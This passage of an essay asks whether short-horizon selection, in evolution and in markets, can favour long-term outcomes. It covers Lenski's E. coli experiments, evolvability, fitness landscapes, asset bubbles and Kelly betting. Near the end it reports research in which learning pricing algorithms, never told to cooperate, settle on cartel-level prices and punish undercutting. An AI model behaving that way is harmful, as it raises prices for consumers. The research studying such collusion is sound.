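so log N(T) − log N(0) is the sum of log w(t) over all the generations. In the long run the type with the highest average log fitness wins, which is the same as the highest *geometric mean* fitness. A's geometric mean is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, and B's is 1.1. Fluctuations always pull the geometric mean below the ordinary average. If they are moderate, the difference is roughly the variance divided by twice the average, so a type can gain by making its reproduction steadier even at some cost to the average.

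Selection still acts on one generation at a time. If A and B start with equal numbers, A makes up 65% of the population after the first good year, 40% after the bad year that follows, and less than 2% after 20 generations. Each year's change in share depends only on that year's fitness and the shares left by previous years. If three years in four had been good, A would have come to dominate the population instead.

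*Bet-hedging* is a trait that lowers average reproduction but makes it less variable. Suppose wet and dry years alternate for a desert plant whose seeds can either germinate or stay dormant. A germinating seed leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed always survives. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates each year, the population multiplies by 1 + 3g in a wet year and by 1 − g in a dry one. With g = 1, the average is 2, the highest possible, but the first dry year leaves no seeds. The product (1 + 3g)(1 − g) is largest at g = 1/3. The population then doubles in wet years, shrinks by a third in dry years, and grows by a third over each pair of years. Plants that hold back two-thirds of their seeds therefore leave the most descendants, even though each seed that stays dormant in a wet year gives up four offspring.

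### Replaying a race between bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. They have grown in a glucose solution for most of the time since. Researchers freeze samples along the way so they can revive bacteria from earlier generations and let them evolve again.

Woods, Barrick and colleagues (*Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, 2011) revived a sample from generation 500 of one population. They knew from later samples which mutations had taken over, so they picked two clones whose type would win and two whose type would die out. All four were 13 to 23% fitter than the original strain. But the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers, and if that gap had stayed constant, the winners would have gone extinct in about another 350 generations.

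A rough calculation gives the same time to extinction. Fitness in this experiment is a ratio of growth rates, so a type with a 6.3% deficit shrinks relative to its rivals by a little over 4% each time they double. After 350 generations it would make up only about one cell in four million. The laboratory transfers about five million cells each day, so only about one cell of that type would be carried over.

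To test whether the winners had simply been lucky, the team restarted evolution ten times from each clone and let the 40 populations run for 883 generations. The first beneficial mutations to spread raised fitness by 1.8 percentage points more in the winners' populations, which still left them about 4.5% behind. By the end they were 2.1% ahead on average, so the winners had better prospects, although not every winner's descendant beat every loser's.

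Part of the reason lay in *topA*, a gene that affects how tightly DNA coils. The winners and losers had different mutations in it, at neighbouring positions. A later mutation in a second gene, *spoT*, is highly beneficial in combination with the winners' version of *topA* but has little or no benefit with the losers' version. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 populations restarted from winners and in none of the 20 restarted from losers. The losers had improved faster at first, but their version of *topA* left them without this route to further improvement. Other interactions must have contributed, since most of the populations restarted from winners did not acquire a *spoT* mutation.

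The winners' *topA* mutation spread because it immediately raised fitness by about 13%. It also left this route open, a side effect that later helped decide which version of *topA* survived. This is called *second-order selection* because it acts on the further mutations that a genotype makes possible. It can work only while several lineages coexist long enough for those mutations to appear, as they do in large asexual populations.

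### Citrate and the history of a population

The solution in Lenski's flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 15 years, or some 31,500 generations, cells in one population began to use it. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton et al., 2018) notes that after 30 years it was still the only one of the twelve populations to do so.

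Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the evolution of citrate use. Either it required one extremely rare mutation, which the original strain should have been as likely to produce as any later cells, or earlier mutations had made it possible or more likely, in which case later cells should evolve it more often. They revived clones from different points in the population's history and waited for citrate use to evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, nor among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved citrate use significantly more often, though still rarely, and they concluded that some preparatory change had occurred by generation 20,000.

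One such preparatory mutation was initially useful for a different reason. *E. coli* releases acetate as waste and can feed on it later. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, a mutation that made the enzyme citrate synthase more active improved growth on acetate and later helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction. Once the cells had become good at using citrate, the mutation was a handicap, and new mutations pushed the enzyme's activity below its original level. Leon and colleagues add that a lineage had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition from other improvements had subsided.

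The mutations accumulated with little steering toward citrate use. The mutation that helped growth on acetate would presumably have spread even if the flask had contained no citrate, so the eventual ability to use citrate had no influence on that early step. Selection for citrate use began only when the first citrate users appeared.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) question how much the case reveals about historical contingency. In 2016, they and a colleague selected directly for citrate use and obtained it within about 100 generations. This is good evidence that *E. coli* was always close to evolving the ability, and that Lenski's conditions delayed it by favoring other improvements first. But it does not explain away the difference between early and late clones under those conditions.

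### Lineages that must keep changing

Woods and colleagues observed one race in which better prospects happened to decide the outcome. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey made such prospects matter dozens of times in a row. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has one form that makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of still broth, and another that makes no cellulose and thrives once a mat exists. Each lineage had to switch repeatedly between the two forms by mutation. A culture of mat-builders had six days to produce a mutant of the other form. A single colony of that form then started a new culture, which had three days to produce a mat-builder.

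A lineage that failed to switch in time went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen survivor took its place. The team ran four groups of eight lineages over three years. Cells within each culture still competed by growing quickly, but a lineage's success depended on how readily its cells could mutate into the next form.

One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, lineages with faulty DNA repair took over, and their mutation rates across the genome were 300 and 350 times the normal rate. The fourth group evolved a more precise solution over 80 switches. A single gene that regulates cellulose came to account for 59% of the switches, mostly by gaining or losing a seven-letter stretch of DNA near its start. An extra copy garbles the rest of the gene and disables it, and losing that copy restores it. Cells make copying errors more often where DNA repeats, so each added copy makes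 the next switch more likely. With five extra copies, the gene's mutation rate was more than 10,000 times its original level, while the rate elsewhere had not risen. Extinctions fell from 26% of lineages per switch to 10%.

Before the repeats became common, 24 mutations had disabled and restored the gene in turn. Each spread because it produced the form that did well in the current culture. Several of the restoring mutations also made the cell read the gene more often, up to 30 times as often by the end, and DNA that a cell reads often mutates more. Because these preparatory mutations brought an immediate benefit, they avoid the sceptics' long-standing objection that drift or selection will remove a mutation that only improves later mutations. Wagner (2022) argues that mutations with both an immediate and a later benefit may be fairly common, but he concedes that there is little experimental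 evidence.

In a harsher follow-up, 32 lineages with one extra copy had to switch every day, with populations 30 times smaller. Most made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those failed the next day. The survivors descended from lineages that had instead added three copies. After ten switches, they carried eight extra copies on average and as many as 16.

The bacteria were prepared for the next environment because there were only two, which had alternated throughout the experiment. This evidence better fits the researchers' own statement, in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025), that mechanisms that seem to confer foresight can emerge "without violating the principles of evolution". *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, went further and presented the results as a challenge to the view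 that evolution operates without foresight.

Barnett and colleagues call their conditions contrived, and only one group in four evolved the repeats. They suggest that bacteria which cause disease face similar conditions, because hosts' immune systems repeatedly force them to change their surfaces. Many of these bacteria carry mutation-prone repeats in the relevant genes. The repeats may also help with unfamiliar problems, because a lineage that switches early has time left to adapt in other ways. Additional mutations accompanied 21% of the switches away from mat-building that were made with the repeats, compared with 6% of the others, and some of these mutations improved growth.

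### Can noise make selection far-sighted?

The traits that give a lineage good long-term prospects often put it at a disadvantage in the short term, and it may die out before they help. *Fruit of Preterition* (2026), an unreviewed blog post, argues that random noise can protect such lineages and so make selection effectively far-sighted.

The argument depends on how small a difference selection can act on. Each generation of a population of size N is roughly a random draw of N offspring. For a type with share p, the draw gives the next generation's share a variance of about p(1 − p)/N. A fitness difference of s has a reliable effect only if s·N is at least about 1, and below that level the type's fate is mostly a matter of drift. (The post itself uses "drift" for the effect of fitness differences and calls this the convention in biology, but biologists use the word for the random part.)

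Now suppose the environment changes from time to time, and slow adapters lose an amount δw of fitness as a result. A mutation that speeds up adaptation costs its carriers s. The post's condition for selection to favour the mutation is

1/δw ≤ N ≤ 1/s.

The population must be large enough for selection to act on the benefit but small enough for chance to outweigh the cost. With δw = 0.01 and s = 0.0001, N must lie between 100 and 10,000. In a population of 1,000, δw·N is 10 and s·N is 0.1, so selection acts on the benefit while chance outweighs the cost. In a population of 100,000, s·N is 10 and selection works against the mutation whenever the environment is stable. In a population of 50, chance outweighs both the benefit and the cost.

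The author calls this a "very heuristic derivation" and expects the real dynamics to be more complicated. One complication is that selection takes time. A fitness disadvantage of 0.0001 reduces a type's relative numbers by only about 1% in 100 generations, however large the population is. If the environment changes that often, a type that is already common can easily survive until the next change. But a single copy of a new mutation in a population of 1,000 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over by drift alone, and it usually vanishes within a few generations. Drift can therefore mask a small disadvantage, but it also eliminates most new mutations that have one.

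Noise does not explain the result of Woods and colleagues either, since with millions of cells and a fitness deficit of 6.3%, s·N was far above 1. The eventual winners survived because even strong selection takes hundreds of generations to eliminate a type with millions of members.

The post offers bet-hedging as the clearest real example of far-sighted selection and illustrates it with a tribe that can live in one of two places. In the gardens, its numbers grow tenfold in 99% of generations, but in the other 1% everyone dies. On the heath, they always grow by a factor of 1.1. A tribe in the gardens has a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000, so in the long run only tribes on the heath remain. But this outcome depends on the two tribes not competing for the same space, and has little to do with noise. If they started with equal numbers in a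 shared population limited to one million, the tenfold growth would eliminate the heath-dwellers in about six generations, probably long before the first disaster.

### Valleys and very long climbs

Biologists often picture evolution as movement on a *fitness landscape*, which assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. Selection moves a population uphill, so the population can get stuck on a local optimum when every route to a better genotype first leads down into a *fitness valley*. Even when a population can reach a peak, many routes to it are closed because they include a step that lowers fitness. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known study of five mutations in an *E. coli* enzyme that together greatly increase resistance to an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in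 only 18 of them.

Populations can cross a valley without every member going through it. In *stochastic tunnelling*, a few carriers of a harmful first mutation are always present, and one of them eventually acquires a second mutation that makes the pair beneficial. Suppose each mutation occurs once in 10 million births and the first lowers fitness by 1%. A population of a billion contains about 10,000 carriers of the first mutation at any time, and a double mutant appears about once in 1,000 generations. In a population of 100,000, one appears about once in 10 million generations. Sex can make the crossing harder because it tends to separate the two mutations before the pair becomes common.

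A fitness landscape can have many peaks without trapping most populations on low ones. Srivastava and colleagues cite measured landscapes of bacterial genes that had many peaks, but where populations could still reach high peaks from most starting points.

A landscape can also have a single peak and no valleys but take too long to climb. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, used results about the simplex method to prove that such landscapes exist. From any genotype with n sites that can mutate, fewer than n improving steps are enough to reach the peak. But if a population follows whichever beneficial mutation happens to spread, the average number of steps it needs grows faster than any power of n. The population misses the short route because nothing at a single step distinguishes it from the long ones.

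In 2019 Kaznatcheev extended this to populations that always move to the fittest available mutant. Srivastava and colleagues report that one of his landscapes has only 120 sites, yet the climb would take longer than the time since the Big Bang even if a new mutation spread through the whole population every second. If a landscape of that size were smooth, meaning that each mutation is either always helpful or always harmful, the population would need at most 120 steps, according to a general result in *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024).

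Kaznatcheev also proved a result that applies to every possible step rule, not only the ones in these examples. In a standard family of landscapes, each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on that of K others. Once K is 2 or more, no evolutionary process can quickly find even a local peak on all of these landscapes, unless a whole class of search problems is easier than it appears. Most researchers doubt that it is, according to *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026). In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) used a different method and found that the time needed to reach a new function can grow exponentially with the length of the gene, even when selection favours steps towards the target from a wide region around it.

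The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* draws the optimistic conclusion from the 2019 work that hard landscapes allow open-ended evolution, because a population that never reaches a peak can keep improving. Srivastava and colleagues warn against applying the result to nature yet. Nobody knows whether natural landscapes are this hard, and the models leave out much of real evolution, including sex and changing environments.

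### Evolutionary suicide

Selection can also drive a population extinct, which biologists call *evolutionary suicide*. In a hypothetical meadow, plants compete for light. Each extra centimetre of height reduces a plant's offspring by 0.1. A plant taller than its neighbours gains 0.3 offspring for every centimetre of difference, because it takes their light, and a shorter plant loses as much. If all the plants have the same height h, each leaves 2 − 0.1h offspring. A plant one centimetre taller than the rest leaves 0.2 more, so selection favours extra height at every h. When h exceeds 10 centimetres, the plants no longer replace themselves. At 11 centimetres, they leave 0.9 offspring each. A 12-centimetre mutant leaves 1.1, so it spreads, and once all the plants are that tall, they leave 0.8 each.

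Real plants would probably escape this fate, because as they thinned out they would shade each other less and extra height would no longer be an advantage. Evolutionary suicide requires the harmful trait to stay advantageous until the population collapses. Using mathematical models, Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen showed in 2001 that this can happen only if the population goes abruptly from viable to doomed, without first dwindling towards zero.

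Laboratory bacteria have come close to the same outcome. When *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, its cells gather to form spores together. Some mutants, called cheats, contribute little but end up with more than their share of the spores. In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer put several cheats through repeated rounds of starvation and growth alongside normal cells. Some cheats coexisted with the normal cells and others died out, but in certain mixtures the entire population went extinct.

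Theorists have predicted a similar collapse from rising mutation rates. In an asexual population, a gene that raises the mutation rate can spread along with the beneficial mutations it produces. Gerrish and colleagues argued that this could continue until harmful mutations destroyed the population. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* disputes how general the danger is, because the prediction appears to assume a smooth fitness landscape, and on rugged landscapes mutation rates typically evolved to low values.

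Extinction after a period of evolution does not establish evolutionary suicide, or even that selection was responsible. In Lenski's citrate population, cells that could not use citrate lived alongside those that could for more than 10,000 generations, then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that improved citrate users had driven them out. They restarted evolution 20 times from each of two earlier samples, and the cells that could not use citrate survived every time. The team concluded that a chance disturbance in the laboratory had probably caused the original extinction.

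### Is it only short-term selection on larger units?

A sceptic could accept all these experiments and still argue that selection always favours present success, and that it appears far-sighted only when biologists count the success of lineages instead of individuals.

The replicator equation applies unchanged to the mechanism in Barnett and colleagues' experiment if each type is a lineage and each generation is one switch. Lineages got no credit for switches they had yet to make.

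But selection between lineages is still needed to explain the result. Any mutation that disabled the cellulose regulator gave a cell the same immediate benefit, whether it added a repeat or damaged the gene beyond repair, so competition between cells did not favor repeats over irreparable damage. Lineages with irreparable damage tended to die at the next switch, and copies of the surviving lineages replaced them. The team calculated that all four groups would have died out early without this replacement.

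The sceptic's account fits the other cases less well. Type B overtakes type A through ordinary selection on individuals, not on any larger unit, repeated over good and bad years. In Woods and colleagues' experiment, nobody imposed births and deaths on lineages. The eventual winners had worse immediate prospects than their rivals, and won because of mutations their descendants acquired. Different clones are ahead after one generation and after 883 generations, even though the same bacteria are competing.

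Selection can favour a type for a later benefit only if some carriers are still alive when the benefit arrives. In a population of N, a type that starts out common and has a selective disadvantage of s shrinks to its last few members in about (ln N)/s generations. For a million individuals, that is about 1,400 generations at a disadvantage of 1% and about 140 at 10%. A planner with foresight could preserve the type for longer if the eventual benefit were large enough.

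Experiments with *digital organisms*, computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, illustrate the limit. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* first measured which mutation rate produced the fastest long-term adaptation, then allowed the rate itself to evolve. The evolved rate settled far below the best value. It came close to the best value on a simplified fitness landscape without valleys, but no longer did once valleys were added. Most mutations do harm immediately, so lineages with high mutation rates tended to lose out before any of their members had crossed a valley.

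## Markets of short-horizon traders

The owner of a thirty-year bond can profit from its final payment now by selling the bond to someone who also expects that payment. A market can therefore reward short-sighted people for distant results, as long as each buyer can count on finding another buyer. Carriers of a mutation that will only help their descendants have no similar way to benefit early.

### The resale chain

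Suppose that everyone who buys an asset plans to sell it one period later. Let p(t) be its price, d(t) the dividend, rent or interest it pays at time t, and r the return that traders demand per period. A trader will pay at most the discounted value of what she expects to collect and to sell for:

p(t) = E[ p(t+1) + d(t+1) ] / (1 + r)

Whoever buys from her makes the same calculation a period later, so p(t+1) depends in turn on p(t+2) and d(t+2). After n substitutions,

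p(t) = E[d(t+1)]/(1+r) + E[d(t+2)]/(1+r)² + … + E[d(t+n)]/(1+r)ⁿ + E[p(t+n)]/(1+r)ⁿ.

The last term, the remainder, is the discounted resale price after n periods, and the other terms are payments from the asset itself. Bellman's equation has the same form, with 1/(1+r) as the discount factor, so a price works much like a value function that anyone can look up.

If r is 3%, a bond that pays 100 in thirty years and nothing before then costs 100/1.03³⁰ = 41.20 today and sells for 42.43 next year, when 29 years remain. A trader who holds it for one year earns her 3% without waiting for the 100. But if traders learn today that the borrower will repay only 90, the price drops to 37.08 at once, and she loses a tenth of her money even though she planned to sell long before the bond paid out. This is long-range steering, since the price she will pay depends on what people now expect to happen in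 year thirty. If those forecasts are wrong, the price is wrong too.

Her short horizon still matters if r can change. If the market's rate rises to 4% during the year, she has to sell for 32.07, a loss of 22%, while an owner who waits still collects 100. Traders who dislike this risk will demand a higher return on long bonds than patient owners would, and so will pay less for them.

The substitution also assumes that traders share the same information and beliefs. If they do not, forecasting the next buyer's forecast is not the same as forecasting the payments.

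### When the remainder does not vanish

A bond is worth nothing after it matures, so its remainder disappears. Brunnermeier (2008) points out in *Bubbles* that this leaves only one possible price, provided rational investors can sell as much as they like. Shares and land have no maturity date. If their remainder shrinks to zero as n grows, the price equals the present value of all future payments. Otherwise the price is higher, and economists call the excess a *bubble*. The Chicago Fed distinguishes this meaning from the popular one of a boom followed by a crash, since an asset can be overpriced for a long time without crashing.

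A share that pays 3 a year forever is worth 100 at a discount rate of 3%. If it trades at 110, a buyer earns 3% only if she can sell it for 110.30 next year, so the excess of 10 also has to grow by 3% a year, reaching 192 after a century. Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described a version in which the bubble may burst. If the chance of bursting is 10% each year, the excess has to grow by 14.4% in every year that it survives, to compensate buyers for the risk. No buyer in either example makes a mistake, because each pays a price that is reasonable given what the next one will pay.

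A bubble that grows at rate r will eventually outgrow the economy unless the economy grows at least as fast. Grossman and Yanagawa (1993) summarise theoretical results showing that rational bubbles are impossible among a fixed number of traders who live forever. They are also impossible in an economy that doesn't grow, however short or long the traders' horizons are, but they can exist in a growing economy where new generations keep arriving.

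Hirano and Toda's *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets* (2024) describes economies where a bubble is unavoidable. In one example, people earn an income when young and live on their savings when old. The young always spend the same share of their income on the economy's only asset, which they later sell to the next generation, so its price rises in step with incomes. If incomes grow by 2% per generation and the asset's payments stay constant, the payments become an ever smaller fraction of the price. Hirano and Toda prove that without economy-wide risk, a bubble exists exactly when these fractions, d(t)/p(t), add up to a finite number over all future periods. Here they shrink by about 2% each generation, so their sum is finite and the price contains a bubble. An older theorem by Manuel Santos and Michael Woodford rules out bubbles if the payments remain a significant share of the economy,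 but in this example that share shrinks toward zero.

Such a remainder is hard to detect in real markets because nobody can observe payments in the distant future. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2016), in *No-Bubble Condition*, tested for one in the housing markets of the United Kingdom and Singapore, where some homes are owned forever and others are held on leases of more than 700 years. The difference in price is what buyers pay today for everything after the lease ends. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a million pounds due in 700 years is worth about a tenth of a penny today, so a noticeable difference would suggest a bubble. They found no such difference, even in periods when many people thought there was a large bubble.

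*Rational Bubbles in UK Housing Markets* (Domeij and Ellingsen, 2020) is a comment on what the British comparison implies. One reason for caution is that many British leaseholders have a legal right to extend their leases. A lease that its owner can keep extending has no real end date, so it might also carry a bubble.

### A chain that can break

A bond's payment is public knowledge, but news about the distant future often starts with a few people. The resale chain then depends on a supply of traders who have heard the news. *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1993) models what happens if these traders have short horizons.

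Suppose a trader learns that a mining company will strike silver twenty periods from now, but she has to sell after one period. Her order hardly moves the price, since other traders cannot tell that she knows anything. She can profit only if another informed trader bids the price up before she sells. He will do so only if he expects a third to follow him, and so on until the strike.

Suppose, as a simplification, that an informed successor appears with 90% probability in each period and that the chain fails for good the first time none appears. The chance that it survives twenty periods is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the news would have only about an eighth of its full effect on what the first trader is willing to pay.

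With trading costs, the news would have no effect if it arrived too early. Suppose it is worth 10 to the trader who still holds the shares at the strike, and each earlier trade costs 0.5. If a buyer needs one more successor, buying is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5. If she needs two, it is worth 0.9 × 8.5 − 0.5 = 7.15. With ten it is worth 0.23, and with eleven it loses money. A trader who hears the news that early won't buy, and neither will anyone before her, because the chain of later buyers they would rely on never starts. This agrees with Dow and Gorton's conclusion that prices stay inefficient until the event is close enough.

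Professional investors face deadlines like those in the model. Clients withdraw money from funds that lose over a few months, so a manager who bets against an overpriced share may have to close the bet when the price is furthest from its true value. Brunnermeier cites his own work with Stefan Nagel, which found that hedge funds, some of the most sophisticated investors in the market, held unusually many expensive technology shares between 1998 and 2000 and did not push prices back towards fundamentals. Jann (2015) shows that informed traders under short-term evaluation can end up in either of two self-fulfilling situations. If they expect prices to adjust soon, they trade and prices adjust, but otherwise they stay out and prices don't reflect what they know.

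### Learning what the others know

Short horizons can also affect which facts traders choose to learn. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd on the Street*, consider an asset whose value is the sum of two unknown numbers, a and b. Each speculator has time to learn only one. Half of the speculators' orders go through on the first day and half on the second, and everyone sells on the third. No speculator knows in advance on which day their order will go through.

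If the asset's value becomes public before speculators sell, they do best by learning what others don't know. If many already study one piece of information, their trades have moved the price to reflect it, so a newcomer gains more by studying another. The speculators then divide their efforts in the way that makes prices most informative.

If the value never becomes public before the speculators sell, one who studies b alone gains nothing, because no later order will move the price in her direction. If everyone studies a, those who buy on the first day profit when the others' orders raise the price on the second. Herding is the only stable outcome, and the price contains no information about the half of the asset's value that nobody studies. In a numerical example with 20 speculators, a 25% chance of early publication was enough to keep research evenly divided, but with a 5% chance the speculators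 herded.

Speculators can even herd on something irrelevant to the asset, such as a pattern in old price charts, provided they have a small chance of selling at the true value. Without that chance, if all speculators followed charts, the dealers who set prices would know that the orders contained no information and would ignore them. A small chance keeps some speculators interested in the true value, so dealers respond to orders, and a large enough group of chartists can profit from moving the price together. Froot and colleagues proved that such trading can be profitable, but they relied on numerical solutions for the claim that speculators would choose to study the charts instead of the value.

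Froot and colleagues' result also depends on who buys on the third day. If the buyers were new informed traders who held the asset to the end, the price would reflect both a and b, and the herding would disappear. They concede this, but expect herding to return in a more realistic market where each new group also sells early.

### Short holding periods and informative prices

In other models, short-term trading does less harm. *The Beauty Contest and Short-Term Trading* (Cespa and Vives, 2015) studies traders who must sell after one period in a market where uninformed buying and selling persist. For example, mutual funds that lose clients may sell shares for several quarters in a row.

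This persistence helps later traders interpret demand. If informed investors traded boldly on the first day, their information is already in the price, so heavy buying on the second day probably comes from uninformed traders. Some of the first day's demand was then probably uninformed too. The second-day price therefore reacts less to the buying, which makes selling at that price less risky and encourages informed investors to trade boldly on the first day. Timid trading is also self-fulfilling, because it leaves later prices volatile, and the prospect of that volatility discourages bold trading early on. Short horizons are thus compatible with informative prices, although Cespa and Vives do not show that a market will settle on the better outcome.

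*Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2016) finds that prices can be very informative about long-term value even when traders turn over their holdings rapidly. The traders in its model have precise information, strongly disagree about whose is best, and sell quickly because their information soon goes stale. In the model in *On the effects of restricting short-term investment* (Crouzet, Dew-Becker and Nathanson, 2018), banning positions shorter than a month makes price movements within the month uninformative but leaves longer movements as informative as before.

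These two models don't contradict those of Froot and colleagues or Dow and Gorton, because "short-term" has a different meaning in each pair. Kyle and colleagues' traders forecast long-term growth but revise their positions often. Crouzet and colleagues' investors all care about their wealth at the same distant date, and they make all their trades on the first day. In the pessimistic models, prices are damaged because traders have to sell before the facts come out. High turnover is therefore poor evidence that a market is myopic.

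*Are Financial Markets Too Short-Term?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, tentatively concludes that markets neglect slow information. It argues that few traders have the capital to exploit a big insight about the next decade, and that ambitious traders would rather prove their skill through many quick bets than wait ten years for a single bet to pay off. A planned test of a related idea never took place.

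Laboratory markets allow a more direct comparison because the experimenter decides when people must sell. In *Investment Horizons and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets*, Hirota, Huber and colleagues (2015) had successive groups of participants pass a security along until it matured. For the same maturity, prices strayed further from the correct value as holding periods became shorter and the security changed hands more often. Prices tended to be too high when the market had plenty of cash and too low when it had little. In *Asset price volatility and investment horizons*, Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2021) observed that participants with short horizons jointly settled on extrapolating trends, which made the expected trends occur.

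In a Bank of Canada experiment, *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, prices again tended to deviate from fundamental value when traders had short horizons, but a modest share of long-horizon traders was enough to steady them. This is encouraging for real markets, which usually have some long-term owners. The resale chain is mathematically valid, but people in these experiments evidently don't reason backwards through many future buyers, and they price more accurately when some traders have long horizons and don't need to.

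### Selection by wealth

Markets also favour some traders over others, since those who bet well have more money for the next bet. Wealth is the persistent state that links one bet to the next, and a myopic rule that works well in the long run can make the traders who use it richer even if nobody understands why it works.

Imagine a repeated bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In each round, traders divide all their wealth between heads and tails, and those who backed the right side share the whole pot in proportion to their stakes. Let w_i be trader i's share of total wealth, b_i(s) the fraction she puts on outcome s, and p(s) the fraction that the market as a whole puts on it. If s occurs, her new share is

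w_i · b_i(s) / p(s).

This is the replicator equation with bets in place of fitness, so the highest average logarithm again wins in the long run.

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, showed in 1956 that a trader maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth by betting in proportion to the true probabilities, which here means 60% on heads and 40% on tails. If a rival puts 80% on heads, each head multiplies her wealth relative to his by 0.75 and each tail doubles it. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, she has gained on him by a factor of about 35,000. A third trader who maximises expected wealth would put everything on whichever side was underpriced and would eventually lose it all, even with accurate beliefs.

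The Kelly trader looks only one round ahead, but she makes the same bets as a planner who wants the highest expected logarithm of wealth after a thousand rounds. The logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term per round, and in this game each bet affects only its own round's term, so maximising the expected value of each term also maximises the expected total.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that such traders come to dominate an asset market, and that prices then approach the true probabilities. The result requires all traders to save at the same rate. If the rival with 80% on heads reinvests 90% of his wealth each round and the Kelly trader only 80%, he overtakes her despite his worse bets. Her probabilities must also be right, or at least closer to the truth than other traders'. In later work, Blume and Easley let traders choose how much to save. Accurate traders then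 outlast inaccurate ones, whatever their attitude to risk, if everyone is equally patient, total wealth stays bounded and there is a market for every risk. This result can fail if some risks have no market.

Selection of this kind can be very slow. If a trader puts 62% on heads, the Kelly trader needs about 2,700 tosses to increase his wealth tenfold relative to that trader's. Someone who makes one important bet a year will retire long before selection has had much effect. Paul Samuelson also objected that a rule's eventual dominance gives people who feel differently about risk no reason to follow it. He was right, but the selection argument requires only that wealth shift toward traders who follow the rule, whatever their reasons.

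### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Sellers who cooperate on high prices usually have to think ahead, because each could earn more today by undercutting the others. Economists traditionally explain this restraint as fear of a later price war. In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would come to cooperate on high prices by themselves.

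"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" describes experiments in which two programs set prices in a simulated market. Each used Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates a value for every available price, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they settled on prices that typically earned them 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over ordinary competition. The figure was about 64% with three sellers and about 56% with four.

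To see what supported these prices, the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for one round. The rival cut its price in response, and both returned to the old level over the next several rounds, which looks like punishment followed by reconciliation. The programs in this experiment had a long horizon themselves, with a discount factor of 0.95. When the researchers lowered the discount factor, the extra profit shrank, and it was much smaller for programs that gave almost no weight to future profit or had no memory of past prices.

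Short-sighted pricing programs can also keep prices high if they happen to test the same prices at the same time. Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns 10, and if both charge the low price, each earns 6. If only one charges the low price, that seller earns 12 and the other earns 3. Each seller uses a program that records what each price has earned without taking the rival's price into account. If the two programs test the same price on the same days, they record 10 for the high price and 6 for the low one. Neither records the 12 that a seller would earn by undercutting alone, so both estimate that the high price earns more.

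Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai reported in 2021 that a standard family of algorithms can set prices close to the cartel level, even though the algorithms neither plan ahead nor model competitors. This happened when sales were predictable, because identical algorithms then tested prices in sync. When sales were noisier, the tests fell out of sync and prices dropped towards the competitive level.

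Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza found a related effect in Q-learning programs that have no memory of past prices and so cannot punish each other. Each program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so its estimates for other prices become outdated. The two programs' estimates can then become linked, and both keep returning to the high price. The effect disappears if each program also updates its estimates for the prices it didn't charge, using what those prices would have earned.

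Work published in 2025 further weakens the connection between high prices and long horizons. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and colleagues proved that high prices can arise even if both sellers pursue their own revenue and neither can make a threat. One seller uses any algorithm that in the long run does about as well as the best fixed price. The other draws its prices from a fixed probability distribution, whatever the first seller does. Prices end up close to the monopoly level. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated learning programs that trade shares and found that they could earn excess profits with or without threats. Under some conditions the programs learned to punish, and under others they shared a learning bias that made all of them trade too cautiously.

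Simulations don't establish that shops or petrol stations behave like this. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues found that margins in local markets with two stations rose only if both had adopted pricing software. The rise took about a year to appear, which fits gradual learning. But the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing behaviour which stations used the software, and the higher margins could reflect either punishment of price cuts or programs that never discovered the advantage of undercutting.

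A regulation against software with memory or a high discount factor could prevent the price wars that Calvano and colleagues observed, but it would not affect the programs that Hansen and colleagues studied, which have neither.

### Competition and gradual disempowerment

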